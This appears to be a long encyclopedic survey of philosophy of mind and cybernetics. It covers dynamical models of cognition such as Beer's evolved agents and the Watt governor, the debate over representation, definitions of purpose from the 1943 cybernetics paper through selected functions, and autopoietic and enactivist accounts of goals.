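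Fitzpatrick's agent also made a simpler distinction than it appeared to, separating circles from diamonds by width, which it measured by the gap between the signals of two sensors. Beer had speculated that such agents might separate smooth objects from pointed ones. Fitzpatrick's circles were 30 units across, and his diamonds, with sides of 30, were 42.4 units from corner to corner. When he enlarged a circle to 42.4, the agent avoided it, and when he shrank a diamond to a width of 30, the agent caught it. Every agent he evolved for this task relied on width in some way, and attempts to evolve one that could separate circles from diamonds of equal width had limited success. Beer's own agent may have used a different cue. For Fitzpatrick's agents, "categorising shapes" describes what he wanted them to do more accurately than what they did.

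### Dynamics and information

Beer and Paul Williams analysed a harder task in 2015. Their agent first observed a falling object, the cue, but could not act on it. A second object, the probe, then fell, and the agent had to catch or avoid it depending on whether it was larger or smaller than the cue. The agent therefore had to retain something about the cue until the probe arrived.

Their dynamical analysis follows the network's state through each trial. Early in the probe's fall, the states in all trials head towards a single attractor. As the sensory input changes, that attractor is replaced by two, one for catching and one for avoiding, and the trials separate into two bundles. Mathematicians call a change in the number or type of attractors a *bifurcation*. The loss of the wiper pattern in Kelso's experiment is another example.

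The informational analysis measures how much a neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about the size of an object. If eight cue sizes are equally likely and the activity differs for each, the neuron carries three bits of information about size. If the activity shows only whether the cue was one of the four larger or four smaller sizes, the neuron carries one bit. Beer and Williams used this measure to trace where the network kept information about the cue. They found that one neuron carried the most information about the relative size of cue and probe when the two bundles were furthest apart.

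A dynamical analysis can follow a single trial, but the amount of information in a neuron depends on what its activity would have been in other trials with other sizes. Neither analysis is therefore just a less detailed version of the other. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer accordingly treats the two theories as mathematical lenses for examining the same system, whereas van Gelder presented two competing accounts of what cognition is.

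### Whether the arm angle represents speed

Van Gelder's claim that the governor works without representations has drawn the most criticism. Bechtel argues that the arm angle does represent the engine's speed. On his account, a representation carries information about something for a user, and it has that role because of how it originated. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn speed into an angle that the valve linkage could use.

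Van Gelder objected that the angle of the arms does not even correlate properly with the speed, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed changes. Bechtel replies that a representation can be late or wrong. An alarm designed to detect radiation leaks still represents a leak even if it has only ever gone off by mistake.

Van Gelder's deepest objection was that speed and angle continuously determine each other, and that this relation is too subtle for the concept of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no conflict, since a state can stand in for something while helping to change it. A faulty governor supports Bechtel's view. If someone fits longer arms but leaves the linkage from angle to valve unchanged, the arms will reach 60° at a lower speed than before. The valve then closes too early and the engine runs slow. It is natural and useful to explain this fault by saying that the angle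 now represents the speed as higher than it is. A dynamicist can derive the same result from the equation without using the word "represents", but this doesn't show that the word is mistaken.

Bechtel's conclusion is modest, however, because by the same standard the bent metal strip in an old thermostat represents the temperature of the room. Few dynamicists would have much reason to deny representations this simple, and Bechtel suspects that they really object to sentence-like symbols in the head. Theorems on internal models address the further question of whether good control *requires* a stand-in for the thing controlled.

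Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, finds van Gelder inconsistent about representation. Van Gelder praises the governor for lacking representations but allows that dynamical models of cognition may contain them, as attractors or paths through state space. Eliasmith asks why the governor would not count as representational by such generous standards.

Eliasmith also objects to van Gelder's suggestion that cognitive systems may be more like the governor than like a Turing machine, the abstract device that defines what digital computers can do. He argues that a Turing machine mathematically defines a whole class of systems, while the governor is a single physical device, with no rule for deciding which systems are relevantly similar to it. Van Gelder's 1998 definition of quantitative systems partly meets this objection, but without relying on the governor.

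Eliasmith also complains that van Gelder uses "computation" only for the manipulation of symbols. Researchers who model the mind with neural networks usually say that their networks compute, although the networks are also dynamical systems. The same is true of van Gelder's main cognitive example, a model of decision-making by Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, who described its operations as computations carried out by a neural system. Much of the apparent conflict between dynamics and computation disappears if "computation" has this broader meaning.

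### Absent objects and known mistakes

A governor is always in contact with the engine it regulates. In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that some tasks are "representation-hungry" because this kind of contact is missing. A person planning next year's holiday must consider places out of sight and events that may never happen. Other tasks depend on abstract properties, such as an object's monetary value, that have no single physical sign that a sensor could detect. Clark and Toribio thought agents need internal stand-ins to cope with such cases.

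Beer and Williams's agent is a modest example of the first kind, because the cue is gone when the agent must act on its size. A dynamical account can explain what the agent does, so such accounts can cover behaviour that depends on an absent object. But the explanation includes an internal state that varies with the size of the missing cue and affects the agent's later choice. By Bechtel's standard, this state is a representation. The case therefore supports the use of dynamical models but counts against van Gelder's opposition between dynamics and representation.

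Beer's models are still a long way from activities such as planning a holiday. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that the models can reveal misconceptions about what certain behaviours require, including behaviours that people expected to need internal representations. This is a reasonable use for them, because even one agent that performs a task without a particular mechanism shows that the task doesn't require it, though people may still use that mechanism.

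A different difficulty, which Clark raises in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, is that people can act against their own judgement. Someone can read and understand a sign forbidding them to flush a faulty toilet, and flush it anyway. A child playing Beer's task as a video game could make a move while knowing that it was a mistake. Beer's agent has no such gap between judgement and action, because the only evidence of its judgement is where it goes. Beer's method of timing the decision also counts a decision as made only when the agent can no longer change course, whereas people make firm decisions and later change their minds.

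Clark does not think the thinking part must lie in the brain, since people also keep track of things with their fingers or on paper. The worry is that a model that treats every influence on behaviour alike will miss the difference between influences that work by changing what someone believes and those that do not. A dynamical model can have separate subsystems for judging and acting, but to explain the flushing case, a theorist would probably have to say what some states of the judging subsystem are about.

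### Dividing a coupled system into parts

Van Gelder also held that the governor's smooth, simultaneous activity has no natural divisions. His own equation for the arms gives a reason to doubt this, because it treats the engine speed ω as a fixed number, although the whole purpose of the governor is to change it. In the second equation, ω varies. The table of resting angles also depends on holding the speed constant, since it shows where the arms would then settle. Beer and Williams call this method a *quasistatic approximation*, in which the modeller treats a changing influence as a series of snapshots and works out what the rest of the system would do in each. Beer's map of velocities is another example.

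Holding part of a coupled system fixed is a legitimate way to analyse it, as long as the modeller remembers that the system may never settle into the state this analysis predicts. But it means that the dynamical model already divides governor from engine, or brain from environment. The modeller chooses what to hold fixed, much as the modeller chose the list of outside quantities in Simon's causal ordering. Smooth equations therefore cannot show that the system itself has no parts.

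A continuous system can have distinct stages. In 2007 Beer and two colleagues evolved agents that learned which of two smells predicted edible food, and relearned it whenever the relation reversed. The simplest successful agents had three neurons. When the researchers sampled the state of such a network just after each smell and each reward or punishment, the states fell into separate clusters, so they could summarise the agent's behaviour as a *finite state machine*, a textbook kind of computer that jumps between a few states according to its input. The clusters reflected the attractors of the continuous system, so the division into steps was not arbitrary. Mitchell had recommended work in this direction in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, a reply to van Gelder, arguing that the key is to understand how information-processing structures can emerge in dynamical systems.

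Bechtel and Zednik defend the search for parts more generally. Bechtel points to fermentation, which regulates itself because some reactions produce molecules that others consume, but biochemists still worked out the separate reactions and the enzymes responsible for them. Bechtel similarly divides the governor into flywheel, arms and valve, each working on a different physical principle.

Zednik argues that Beer's explanation of scanning has the same form. It identifies two parts, describes how each affects the other, and shows how individual interneurons contribute. The summed contributions of four of the five interneurons approximately reproduce the map of velocities for circles. Kelso's equation, by contrast, describes a regularity in the fingers' movements without identifying the parts that produce it. Some philosophers regard such equations as descriptions rather than explanations.

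The dynamicists have a stronger case about where the parts are. In Zednik's reading, the mechanism for telling circles from diamonds has two main components, one of which is the environment, so a complete account of the brain would leave out half of the explanation. Each component's contribution also depends on the state of the other, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the decision is due to the brain.

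### A trained network and its mazes

Researchers have begun to apply this approach to agents trained with modern machine learning. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, to navigate mazes of 10 by 10 squares. The agent could see only the 3-by-3 patch around it and was rarely rewarded. Whenever it reached the goal, the researchers returned it to the start without resetting its internal state, so it could use what it had learned to shorten its next route. It reached the goal in 96 per cent of 10,000 new mazes.

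Li and Liu treated the agent's position and its internal state as a single dynamical system. As the agent became familiar with a maze, this system often settled into a repeating cycle from start to goal and back to the start. A cycle, like a resting point, can be an attractor. To test whether this one was, they temporarily cut the network off from the maze and fed it a fixed sequence of observations. The network could return to the same cycle, which suggests that the cycle was stable and did not depend on a live response from the maze at every step.

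Li and Liu also converted each route into a small image and compared the images with the network's internal states. The two had a correlation above 0.8 along each of ten separate dimensions. To test whether these dimensions affected behaviour, they gave agents the internal states that went with the best route. The agents then typically settled on a successful route in about 50 steps instead of 250, even with all the other dimensions randomised. When Li and Liu randomised the ten dimensions instead, the agents again took about 250 steps.

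This is good evidence that the internal states can carry usable knowledge of a route, but weaker evidence that normal navigation depends on them. Li and Liu write that disrupting these dimensions halves the success rate, but the return to 250 steps only brought the agent back to its ordinary speed. They also conclude that the network gained its spatial knowledge by actively engaging with the mazes, and that passive observation typically fails to provide it. However, they compared the network with randomised networks and with agents that lacked memory or the full training method. Comparing it with a network trained on recordings of another agent's journeys would have tested this conclusion more directly.

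## Purpose defined as feedback towards a goal

The equations of the Watt governor have no term for its purpose, but we still describe it as being there to keep an engine's speed steady. The founders of cybernetics thought science needed this kind of description too. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow proposed a definition of purpose that covers torpedoes, cats and people. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing a gap between the present state and an intended one.

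### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues considered only how an object and its surroundings affect each other, not how the object works inside. They then classified behaviour in a series of steps, each dividing one of the classes from the step before.

| Division | What decides it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object supplies the energy for its output | A soaring bird is passive |
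| Purposeful or purposeless | Whether an observer can interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | A homing torpedo is purposeful, a roulette wheel is not |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Whether signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is under way | The torpedo uses feedback, a frog striking at a fly does not |
| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object acts on where the goal is going to be | A cat chasing a mouse predicts, an amoeba does not |

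"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else, as when a torpedo hits a ship. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it has no such final condition. A gun can serve its owner's purposes, but it has none of its own, since the owner can also fire it at random.

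A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this first-order prediction, because the cat has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee both the target's path and the stone's. They suggest that people may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can manage.

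Rosenblueth and colleagues kept the word "purpose" because of voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink selects that purpose and picks up the glass without choosing which muscles to contract. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, can sit still without obvious trouble, but when they lift a glass the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects does the same, and this resemblance led Rosenblueth and colleagues to propose that the cerebellum regulates the feedback in purposeful movement. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, recounts that Wiener had asked Rosenblueth whether any illness produced such swings, and Rosenblueth at once named purpose tremor.

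### Why the goal need not act backwards

Teleology had a bad name because it seemed to make a later event cause an earlier one, as if the explosion pulled the torpedo towards the ship. Feedback removes this difficulty because each correction has an earlier cause. If a torpedo steers by sound and the ship is off to its right, the ship's noise is louder on the right, and this difference turns the rudder a moment later. Even if the ship escapes or the torpedo runs out of fuel, the torpedo's steering up to that point is the same as it would have been before a hit, so the explosion doesn't cause the steering.

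Rosenblueth and colleagues called purposefulness "quite independent of causality". Nahas considers several readings of this remark. They may have meant that purpose involves circular rather than one-way causation, but their definition of purpose also covers acts without feedback. They may have meant that purpose is only a useful way of describing behaviour. Nahas prefers a third reading, based on the paper's last sentence, in which causality belongs to the study of a thing's internal workings and purpose to the study of its behaviour from outside.

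The claim is still too strong, although that reading makes sense of the text. A second torpedo could follow a pre-recorded path that happens to match the ship's movements. It would behave just like the homing torpedo, and an observer could tell them apart only by making the ship turn and seeing which torpedo followed. Whether signals from the goal change the behaviour is a causal question. Purpose in this sense therefore depends on causation, though not on later causes and largely not on what the machinery is made of.

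Rosenblueth and colleagues' classification also contains a tension. They write that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", because signals from the goal have to direct it at some time. But in the same passage they describe purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a frog's strike, which is too fast for a signal from the eye to reach the muscles in time to correct it.

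Nahas suggests that they use "feedback" in two senses, so that a signal from the goal may either start an action or keep adjusting it. This fits the frog, which sees the fly before it strikes. It doesn't fit another of their examples, a machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object, because the machine is insensitive to light and receives no signal from its goal. A signal that only starts a movement also isn't negative feedback by their own definition, which requires the remaining error to control the behaviour. It is simpler to drop the claim that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback and keep their division of purposeful behaviour into two classes, with feedback and without it. Feedback is then one way of reaching a goal, and the frog's strike must be purposeful for some other reason.

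### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacked nearly every definition in the paper. He observed that a motionless object would count as behaving if other things moved around it, and that the paper never defines "correlation". The missing definition matters because a clock whose spring runs out at midnight has reached a final condition correlated with midnight, yet nobody thinks the clock was trying to reach it. Taylor suspected that people can identify a machine's goal only by assuming human purposes without saying so.

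Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of a car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls replaced the driver. They also widened their class of purposeful things to include, as Nahas notes, passive objects such as a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel.

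The car is a good example because an engineer would use the same equations for both drivers, but the compass is a poor one because a needle that swings north is hard to distinguish from any other object that comes to rest. Taylor admitted that he had offered no alternative to the cyberneticians' definition, and then proposed that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief, perhaps an unconscious one, that the behaviour will help to bring it about. This definition excludes both the needle and the torpedo. However, it explains purpose by two states that are themselves directed at things, and this directedness is much of what the cyberneticians were hoping to explain.

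Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, remarks that critics of the 1943 paper mostly objected to its black-box behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological", while both sides took the concept of feedback for granted. The black-box behaviourism was the weaker part of the paper. Powers counted the paper among earlier attempts to deal with inner purposes, but thought that such qualitative arguments had not settled the issue. His own theory describes the inside of the system and places a reference value there.

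### Missing goals and too many goals

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two problems for defining purpose as feedback from a goal. The first is that the goal may be absent. A cat may wait at an empty mouse hole, and people have searched for the philosopher's stone. No signals can come from an absent mouse or a stone that never existed, so the 1943 definition gives neither the cat nor the searchers a goal. The second is that a single piece of behaviour fits many end states. A cat that closes in on a mouse also closes in on the mouse's fleas, and nothing in the cat's path shows that it is after the mouse rather than the fleas.

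An internal reference value can explain purposeful behaviour even when the goal is missing. A thermostat set to 20°C in a house with a broken furnace still has its setting, although the room may never reach it. Likewise, the waiting cat could have a reference for a certain sight or smell and would keep waiting as long as its perception didn't match. Downes quotes a related proposal that markers for goals, rather than the goals themselves, start and stop goal-directed actions. Von Uexküll's tick, for example, drops at the smell of butyric acid whether or not the smell comes from a mammal.

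The search for the philosopher's stone is harder to explain with a reference value. The alchemist has never seen the stone, so he can't have a reference value for how it looks and has to represent it by description, as the thing that turns lead into gold. A reference value explains how an absent goal can guide behaviour, but not how an internal state comes to be about something that does not exist.

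The test for the controlled variable can rule out many candidate goals. A thermostat that keeps the living room at 20°C may also keep the hall at 17°C and stop the pipes from freezing. If Kennaway's candle keeps the sensor 5 degrees warmer than the room, the room settles at about 15°C and the hall cools too, while the sensor stays near 20°C. The controlled variable is therefore the temperature at the sensor, and the rest are side effects.

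Reference values pick out one goal by defining it in terms of what the system senses, so we can no longer say that the system has been deceived about its real goal. If a candle warms a thermostat's sensor to 20°C while the room stays cold, most people would say that the thermostat has been fooled, because it is supposed to heat the room. But if its goal is simply 20°C at the sensor, it has succeeded perfectly. The same applies to a tick that drops onto a warm object smeared with butyric acid.

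### Persistence and plasticity

Other writers kept to behaviour but described it more carefully. The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff gave the most exact version in 1950, which he called *directive correlation*. A response is directively correlated with a circumstance, for a given goal, if three conditions hold: some common factor changes both, the two keep matching in the way that produces the goal over a range of changes, and mismatched pairs of response and circumstance fail to produce it.

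A heater that warms a room by 5°C per kilowatt must supply 3 kilowatts to bring it to 20°C when it is 5°C outside, and 5 kilowatts when it is −5°C. If the two outputs were swapped, the room would reach 30°C in the milder weather and 10°C in the colder. A thermostat with a gain of 10 kilowatts per degree below the target supplies 2.9 and 4.9 kilowatts, almost exactly what is needed in each case.

Directive correlation does not require feedback. Some boilers calculate the heating from the outdoor temperature, without measuring the room's. They match heating to weather as well as boilers that do measure it, but they cannot correct for an open window. The direction of a frog's strike varies with the fly's position in the way needed to catch the fly, so the strike has a claim to be purposeful under Sommerhoff's idea, though not under a definition that requires feedback. Sommerhoff's idea does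 not help with the search for the philosopher's stone, because no response would produce the stone.

Following Sommerhoff, the philosopher Ernest Nagel took two features of behaviour as the signs of a goal. Behaviour is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent it from reaching the goal, and *plastic* if it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both with the water content of mammals' blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it.

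### A ball in a bowl

A ball in a bowl is also persistent and plastic. It rolls to the bottom from any side, and it comes back after a push. For small displacements the sideways force on it is

force = −(weight/r) × displacement

where r is the radius of the bowl's curve. This has the same form as the proportional thermostat's rule, with the bottom of the bowl as the reference value and weight divided by r as the gain. If the ball weighs a tenth of a newton and r is 10 centimetres, a steady breeze with a force of a hundredth of a newton moves it about 1 centimetre. On a flat table the breeze would blow it right off. Yet nobody thinks that the ball wants to be at the bottom.

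Nagel's remedy was an independence condition, which requires the value of one variable at a given moment to be compatible with any value of the others. The ball fails this condition because its position fixes the force on it. A room at 15°C meets it, because that temperature is compatible with any level of heating if someone cuts the wire to the furnace. Bedau tries several versions of the condition, and each either admits an absurd case or excludes one it should include.

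A definition of purpose that requires only dependence on at least two independent variables would include a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with local temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces would still include a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it, since both gravity and magnetism act on the bob. If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the definition excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the blood. If the forces must be independent of the disturbances, it excludes every working controller, because a controller has to match the disturbance.

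Nagel's last version of the definition set aside any balance that the system itself brings about. In his example, the Watt governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms once the governor is disconnected from the engine. The match between them therefore comes from how the parts fit together, not from a law of nature alone. Bedau replies that smashing a bowl has the same effect on a ball inside it, so Nagel's revision does not distinguish the governor from the ball. Bedau attributes the repeated failure of such definitions to the attempt to define goals without mentioning anything good or bad.

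The test for the controlled variable may still supply a purely descriptive condition. The ball passes the early steps, because it moves far less than it would on a flat table, but it fails the last step because it doesn't sense the variable. A thermostat has a separate part whose state stands for the room's temperature, so a candle held near that part can make the thermostat act as if the room were warmer than it is. The ball and the pendulums, with or without the magnet, have no such part, so no one can make the ball roll as if it were somewhere else.

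Energy is a less reliable guide to whether a system is controlled. The 1943 paper excludes the ball as passive because its return uses only the energy that the push put in. But a pan of boiling water on a stove has a constant supply of energy, and it stays very close to 100°C however high the flame, because extra heat only boils off more water. The pan regulates its temperature very well without any control, since it has no sensor that could be given a false reading. An observer who relies on behaviour alone could easily mistake it for a very good thermostat, so distinguishing equilibrium from control requires looking inside the system after all.

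### Direction from outside

In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) look for the source of goal-directedness outside the system. They take persistence and plasticity as hallmarks of goal-directed systems and argue that both are produced by a *field*, which is any larger physical structure that surrounds and guides a smaller thing. A homing torpedo, for example, is guided by the sound field of its target ship. If a current pushes the torpedo off course, the sound guides it back (persistence), and it can find the ship from any starting point where it can detect the sound (plasticity). Similarly, a young sunflower turns with the sun, but it stops swinging from east to west in a greenhouse with a fixed lamp. The torpedo's electronics and the plant's genes are necessary for these movements, but they contain no information about where the ship or the sun is.

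Babcock and McShea also apply this to harder cases. In an embryo, chemical gradients much larger than any one cell guide the cells' movement, and no single cell's genes could map those gradients. They argue that even a person's intention to buy bread is a kind of field, because it surrounds passing thoughts and keeps directing them back towards the bakery. They offer this idea tentatively, because neuroscientists know little about the structures involved.

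The account is right that guidance needs information, much of which lies outside the thing being guided. However, the sound field carries information about where the ship is, not about whether a torpedo should approach it. A torpedo with reversed wiring would move away from the same ship through the same sound field. Babcock and McShea discuss a similar case, an organism that moves towards light at one stage of life and away from it at another because a gene has switched. They treat the switch as a separate goal-directed system, probably controlled by another field within the embryo. For the torpedo, this would mean tracing the wiring back to an engineer's intention. But the wiring makes the torpedo turn left today, even if the engineer died long ago.

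The ball is also a problem for Babcock and McShea's field theory, since the bowl is a larger structure that surrounds it and guides it to the bottom. This does not contradict their account, because they do not offer necessary and sufficient conditions for being goal-directed, but it leaves the account without a clear line between equilibrium and control. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) challenges the theory on different grounds, classing it with views that explain the ends of living things without appealing to norms, meaning standards of success or failure.

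### A history of selection

The historical account of function is meant to supply norms. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product.

Christopher Boorse's counterexample is a laboratory hose that leaks a gas, which knocks out anyone who comes to repair it. The leak is still there because it knocks people out, but that is hardly its function. Ruth Millikan's version, from 1984, avoids this problem by requiring a history of copying. A thing has a *proper function* if its ancestors did something that helps to explain why copies of them exist now. The leak has no ancestors, so it has no proper function. Millikan's version also allows a thing to have a function that it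 rarely performs. The function of a sperm is to fertilise an egg, although very few sperm do.

This approach handles both of Scheffler's problems better than feedback from a goal does. The waiting cat hunts in a way that caught mice for its ancestors, so it can be hunting mice even at an empty hole. Its ancestors multiplied because they ate mice, not because of fleas. But some of the difficulty remains in the 1943 paper's example of the frog, which will snap at a small dark pellet as readily as at a fly. Frogs that snapped at small dark moving things left more descendants, and so did frogs that caught flies and frogs that got food, because in a pond these were usually the same frogs. Supporters of selected functions disagree about which of these descriptions gives the goal, and therefore about whether the frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

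The approach also makes purpose depend entirely on the past. If a storm in a scrapyard assembled a working thermostat, the device would hold a temperature as well as any other, but by this account it would have no function. Millikan accepts this sort of result. It is tolerable for "function" but seems wrong for "control", which depends on how the device works now.

### The accounts applied to one thermostat

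A thermostat with a candle beside its sensor shows how much the accounts differ. The dial is set to 20°C and the sensor is near 20°C, but the room stays at about 15°C even when the weather changes.

| Account | The thermostat's goal | With the candle lit | A ball in a bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues, 1943 | The final state that an observer takes as its purpose | Depends on the observer | Passive, so not purposeful |
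| Taylor | None, as it has no desires or beliefs | Only the owner's purpose fails | No purpose |
| Internal reference value | 20°C at the sensor | Success | No goal |
| Persistence and plasticity | Whatever state the system keeps returning to | The room's goal has become 15°C | Goal-directed, unless a further condition excludes it |
| Babcock and McShea | The temperature to which the house and its heating guide the air | The air has gone where its surroundings guide it | Apparently goal-directed |
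| Selected function | A room at the temperature on the dial | Failure | No function, unless someone made the bowl to hold balls |

Defining goals by persistence and plasticity gives the least attractive result. Bedau makes the general point that if a goal is whatever a system keeps returning to, a faulty system would count as having a different goal rather than a fault.

The reference value and the selected function lead to opposite conclusions, but both can be right. We need to know that the thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor to predict what the heating will do when the candle burns down. Deciding whether to move the candle requires knowing what the thermostat is for. In ordinary speech, "purpose" covers both facts, though neither can replace the other.

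A thermostat's purpose depends on people. Manufacturers copy the design because customers want warm rooms, and the owner sets the temperature. Nahas argues that artefacts always get their purposes from the agents who make or use them, so a theory modelled on artefacts cannot explain where purposes come from. Natural selection explains the purposes of animals through their evolutionary history, which doesn't require anyone to have wanted anything. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama point out that most philosophers who explain meaning through biological norms still rely on that history. Barandiaran and Rama instead look for the norms in what a living organism has to do to keep itself going.

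## Purpose grounded in self-maintenance

A thermostat set to 20°C would go on heating a house after its occupants had left for good, and if the furnace broke, the cold would make no difference to the thermostat. That is one reason to say that its goal belongs to the people who designed and set it. An animal in the same cold house depends on getting warm to survive. One tradition, running from Immanuel Kant to present-day enactivism, bases purpose on this kind of dependence.

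### Kant's natural purposes

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant was interested in things that are purposes in themselves, and he rejected the idea that natural things exist because they are useful to something else, as if rivers were there for boats. As Weber and Varela (2002) explain in *Life after Kant*, he called something a natural purpose if it is "both cause and effect of itself". A tree's leaves feed the trunk and branches, which hold up the leaves and supply them with water. Each part exists because of the others and for their sake. In a watch, by contrast, one wheel drives another but doesn't produce it, and the watch cannot replace a lost wheel.

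Kant thought that human minds cannot make sense of an organism in purely mechanical terms and so have to judge it as if it were purposive, without knowing whether it really is. He doubted that a Newton would ever explain even a blade of grass without appealing to purpose. Weber and Varela think that biology has since explained how organisms produce themselves, so we no longer have to treat their purposes as merely "as if". They don't credit Darwin with this change, because natural selection explains where a design came from, whereas they want to know what an organism is doing now that makes it a purpose for itself.

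### Autopoiesis and organisational closure

Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the idea of *autopoiesis*, or self-production, in Chile in the early 1970s. Their model case was the single cell. Its metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane stops the ingredients of metabolism from drifting away. More generally, a system is autopoietic if its components keep regenerating the network of processes that produces them and make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings.

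A simple equation, far cruder than any real cell, shows what this circularity does. Let x be the amount of working machinery in a cell and f the food supply:

dx/dt = f × x²/(1 + x²) − x

The first term is production and the second is decay. Production depends on x because only existing machinery can make more, and it levels off when the machinery is using all the food.

| Food supply (f) | Amount at which the cell settles | Amount below which it dies |
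|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2.05 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 1.9 | None | It always dies |

A cell that has settled at 2 still loses machinery and replaces it at the same rate. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought this turnover was the central fact about life. An organism stays the same individual only by continually exchanging its matter, and it is dead once the exchange stops for good.

*Organisational closure* extends the idea beyond chemistry to any network of processes in which each process depends on others in the network to keep existing. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) list seven related notions of closure and complain that people often confuse them with feedback. A thermostat has feedback without closure, because its feedback loop regulates the room's temperature but does not produce or repair the thermostat.

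One widely used version is closure of constraints. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, as the wall of a blood vessel channels blood. The vessels carry oxygen to the heart muscle, and the heart's pumping keeps the vessel walls alive, so each constraint helps to maintain the other. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, this version lets mechanism and purpose belong to a single causal network. It also gives the heart a function without appealing to selected effects. Pumping is the heart's function because the rest of the body, and therefore the heart, depends on it now. If a storm assembled a living cell, its parts would have functions at once, without any history of selection.

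### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that leave it facing in a random direction. It compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds earlier, and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. It therefore drifts towards the sugar, although it never senses which way the sugar lies.

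Varela argued that sugar is food only because the bacterium's metabolism can use it to keep the bacterium going. Weber and Varela distinguish an organism's *environment*, the physical influences on it, from its *world*, which is the same environment evaluated by how it affects the organism's survival. A sugar molecule has the same physical properties whether or not any bacteria are present, but it can be good or bad only for something that has to maintain itself. Enactivists call this evaluation of the surroundings *sense-making*.

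On this view, the bacterium can make mistakes. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use and ignores others that it readily uses. A bacterium that follows a useless chemical is making a mistake if its goal is to keep itself going, although it would be succeeding if its goal were a reference value at its receptors.

But Adler's results also expose a gap in the argument, because a bacterium's receptors can steer it whether or not the chemical helps its metabolism. What is good for the bacterium is therefore distinct from what it responds to, but Weber and Varela tend to equate the two when they write that stimuli matter to an organism only through their meaning for its survival. The two are still partly connected. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) describes how bacteria turn away from sugars and amino acids that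 normally attract them once the concentration is high enough to upset the cell's water balance or acidity.

### Adaptivity and precariousness

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argues that autopoiesis alone cannot support this kind of evaluation, because a system either goes on producing itself or stops, and nothing in the definition makes one living state better than another. Suppose the cell in the equation has a food supply of 1.9 and starts with x at 1. The cell will eventually die, but at first x falls by only 0.05 per unit of time and the cell is still producing itself. Nothing in the cell detects the danger. A theory based on autopoiesis alone cannot account for illness, stress or hunger.

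The missing capacity is *adaptivity*. An adaptive system can tell whether a change is moving it towards or away from the limits of survival, and it acts to reverse dangerous changes before it reaches those limits. If the starving cell could detect its decline and swim to where the food supply is 2.5 before x fell below 0.5, it would recover to 2. For an adaptive system, states can therefore be better or worse by degrees.

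The other condition, *precariousness*, means that each process in the network would run down without support from the others. The decay term in the equation represents this. A thermostat's metal and plastic last for years whatever happens to the room, so its existence does not depend on the temperature it regulates. Because of additions like these, Di Paolo and Thompson (2014) call the common label "autopoietic enactivism" potentially misleading in *The enactive approach*.

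### Goals in a web of habits

Metabolism explains little of what people do from hour to hour. It may explain why someone wants a drink, but not why they want ginger ale in a particular glass. Barandiaran and Rama therefore apply the idea of closure to behaviour. A habit helps to maintain itself, because practising it strengthens the nerves and muscles it uses. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but many interdependent habits form an organisation that can thrive or fall apart, and the need to maintain that organisation supplies norms for each action.

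Barandiaran and Rama define a goal as a temporary attractor within this organisation. It draws behaviour towards an outcome despite obstacles and disappears when the outcome is reached. Their definition requires the attractor to be temporary and part of the wider organisation because, if a goal were simply the state in which a system ends up, every animal's ultimate goal would be to die.

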